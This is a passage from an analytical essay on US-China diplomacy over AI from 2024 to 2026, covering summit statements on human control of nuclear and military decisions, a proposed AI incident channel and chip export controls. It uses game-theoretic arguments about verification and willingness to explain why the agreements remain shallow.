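Governments have also tried to agree on voluntary principles for military AI in general, but support has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a set of principles in Seoul in September 2024. At the next conference, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

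### The record between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement mattered because China had not said this jointly with the United States before, but its depth was probably close to zero. The American government had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and there is no public evidence that China planned to hand the decision to a machine. A leader afraid of an accidental nuclear war, or of losing personal control over the arsenal, would keep humans in charge whatever the other country did. In the running example's terms, *c* is smaller than *b*, so each country would keep the promise without a threat of punishment. Such a threat would be hard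 to carry out because neither country could inspect the software in the other's command system.

The next commitments came in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House used nearly the same words, but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

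The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained the plans on November 10. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

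A warning channel could still help keep governments from mistaking an accident for a breakout and abandoning an agreement that nobody had broken. In the earlier example with δ = 0.9, false alarms removed about half of the agreement's value to each country. But there is no agreement yet for the channel to protect. The channel also depends on a government reporting its own failures, which may reveal how capable its systems are or how badly it guards them. A government would readily report a runaway system that threatened both countries, but would be slower to report a stolen model or a failed secret project. Elias Mercer writes in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

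Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human. The first would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow it once a general had ordered the attack.

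The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but the article mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Until the governments publish a text, it is safer to treat the reported agreement as an American description of a conversation.

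Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which probably explains why it was easy to reach. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Such controls may slow China down, but they also remove a possible penalty for violating an agreement. If access to chips is worth 3 to China and the United States sells them only while China complies, China loses 3 by violating the agreement, but it loses nothing if the United States withholds the chips anyway.

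### Why the agreements are shallow

AI agreements between two countries have so far been no deeper than those among 100, so the number of members is not what keeps them shallow. The broad agreements also fall below the limit for Barrett's consensus treaty. That limit was about 4 percent of full restraint even in one of the least favourable cases, and the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations require roughly none. The trade-off between breadth and depth may become important if governments try to write a demanding treaty, but something else is keeping agreements shallow now.

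One possible explanation is that governments cannot verify limits. This is a serious obstacle to rules about software in weapons or command systems, but a smaller one to limits on large data centres, which are hard to hide. If verification were the only problem, governments that wanted limits would be negotiating over inspections, but none of the published outcomes of the US-China talks mentions inspections.

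Governments have known how to count missiles for half a century, which makes limits on nuclear weapons much easier to verify than limits on AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. The same leaders are avoiding limits even on nuclear weapons, which suggests that unwillingness explains a good part of the lack of limits on AI.

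Trump's remark about preserving the American lead suggests the same thing. A government that expects to win a race may prefer racing to an equal pause. The remark could also be a bargaining position. Dulles had similar reasons for holding out in 1955, but eight years later the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban, all within two months.

The absence of a deep agreement neither refutes nor supports the result that two patient countries can sustain full restraint. The result concerns whether an agreement would last once both had signed it, and it assumes that each prefers joint restraint to a race and can see what the other does. Even when those conditions hold, doing nothing is also stable. Evidence against the result would be a limit that both countries wanted and could check, but that collapsed because the injured party let a violation go unpunished.
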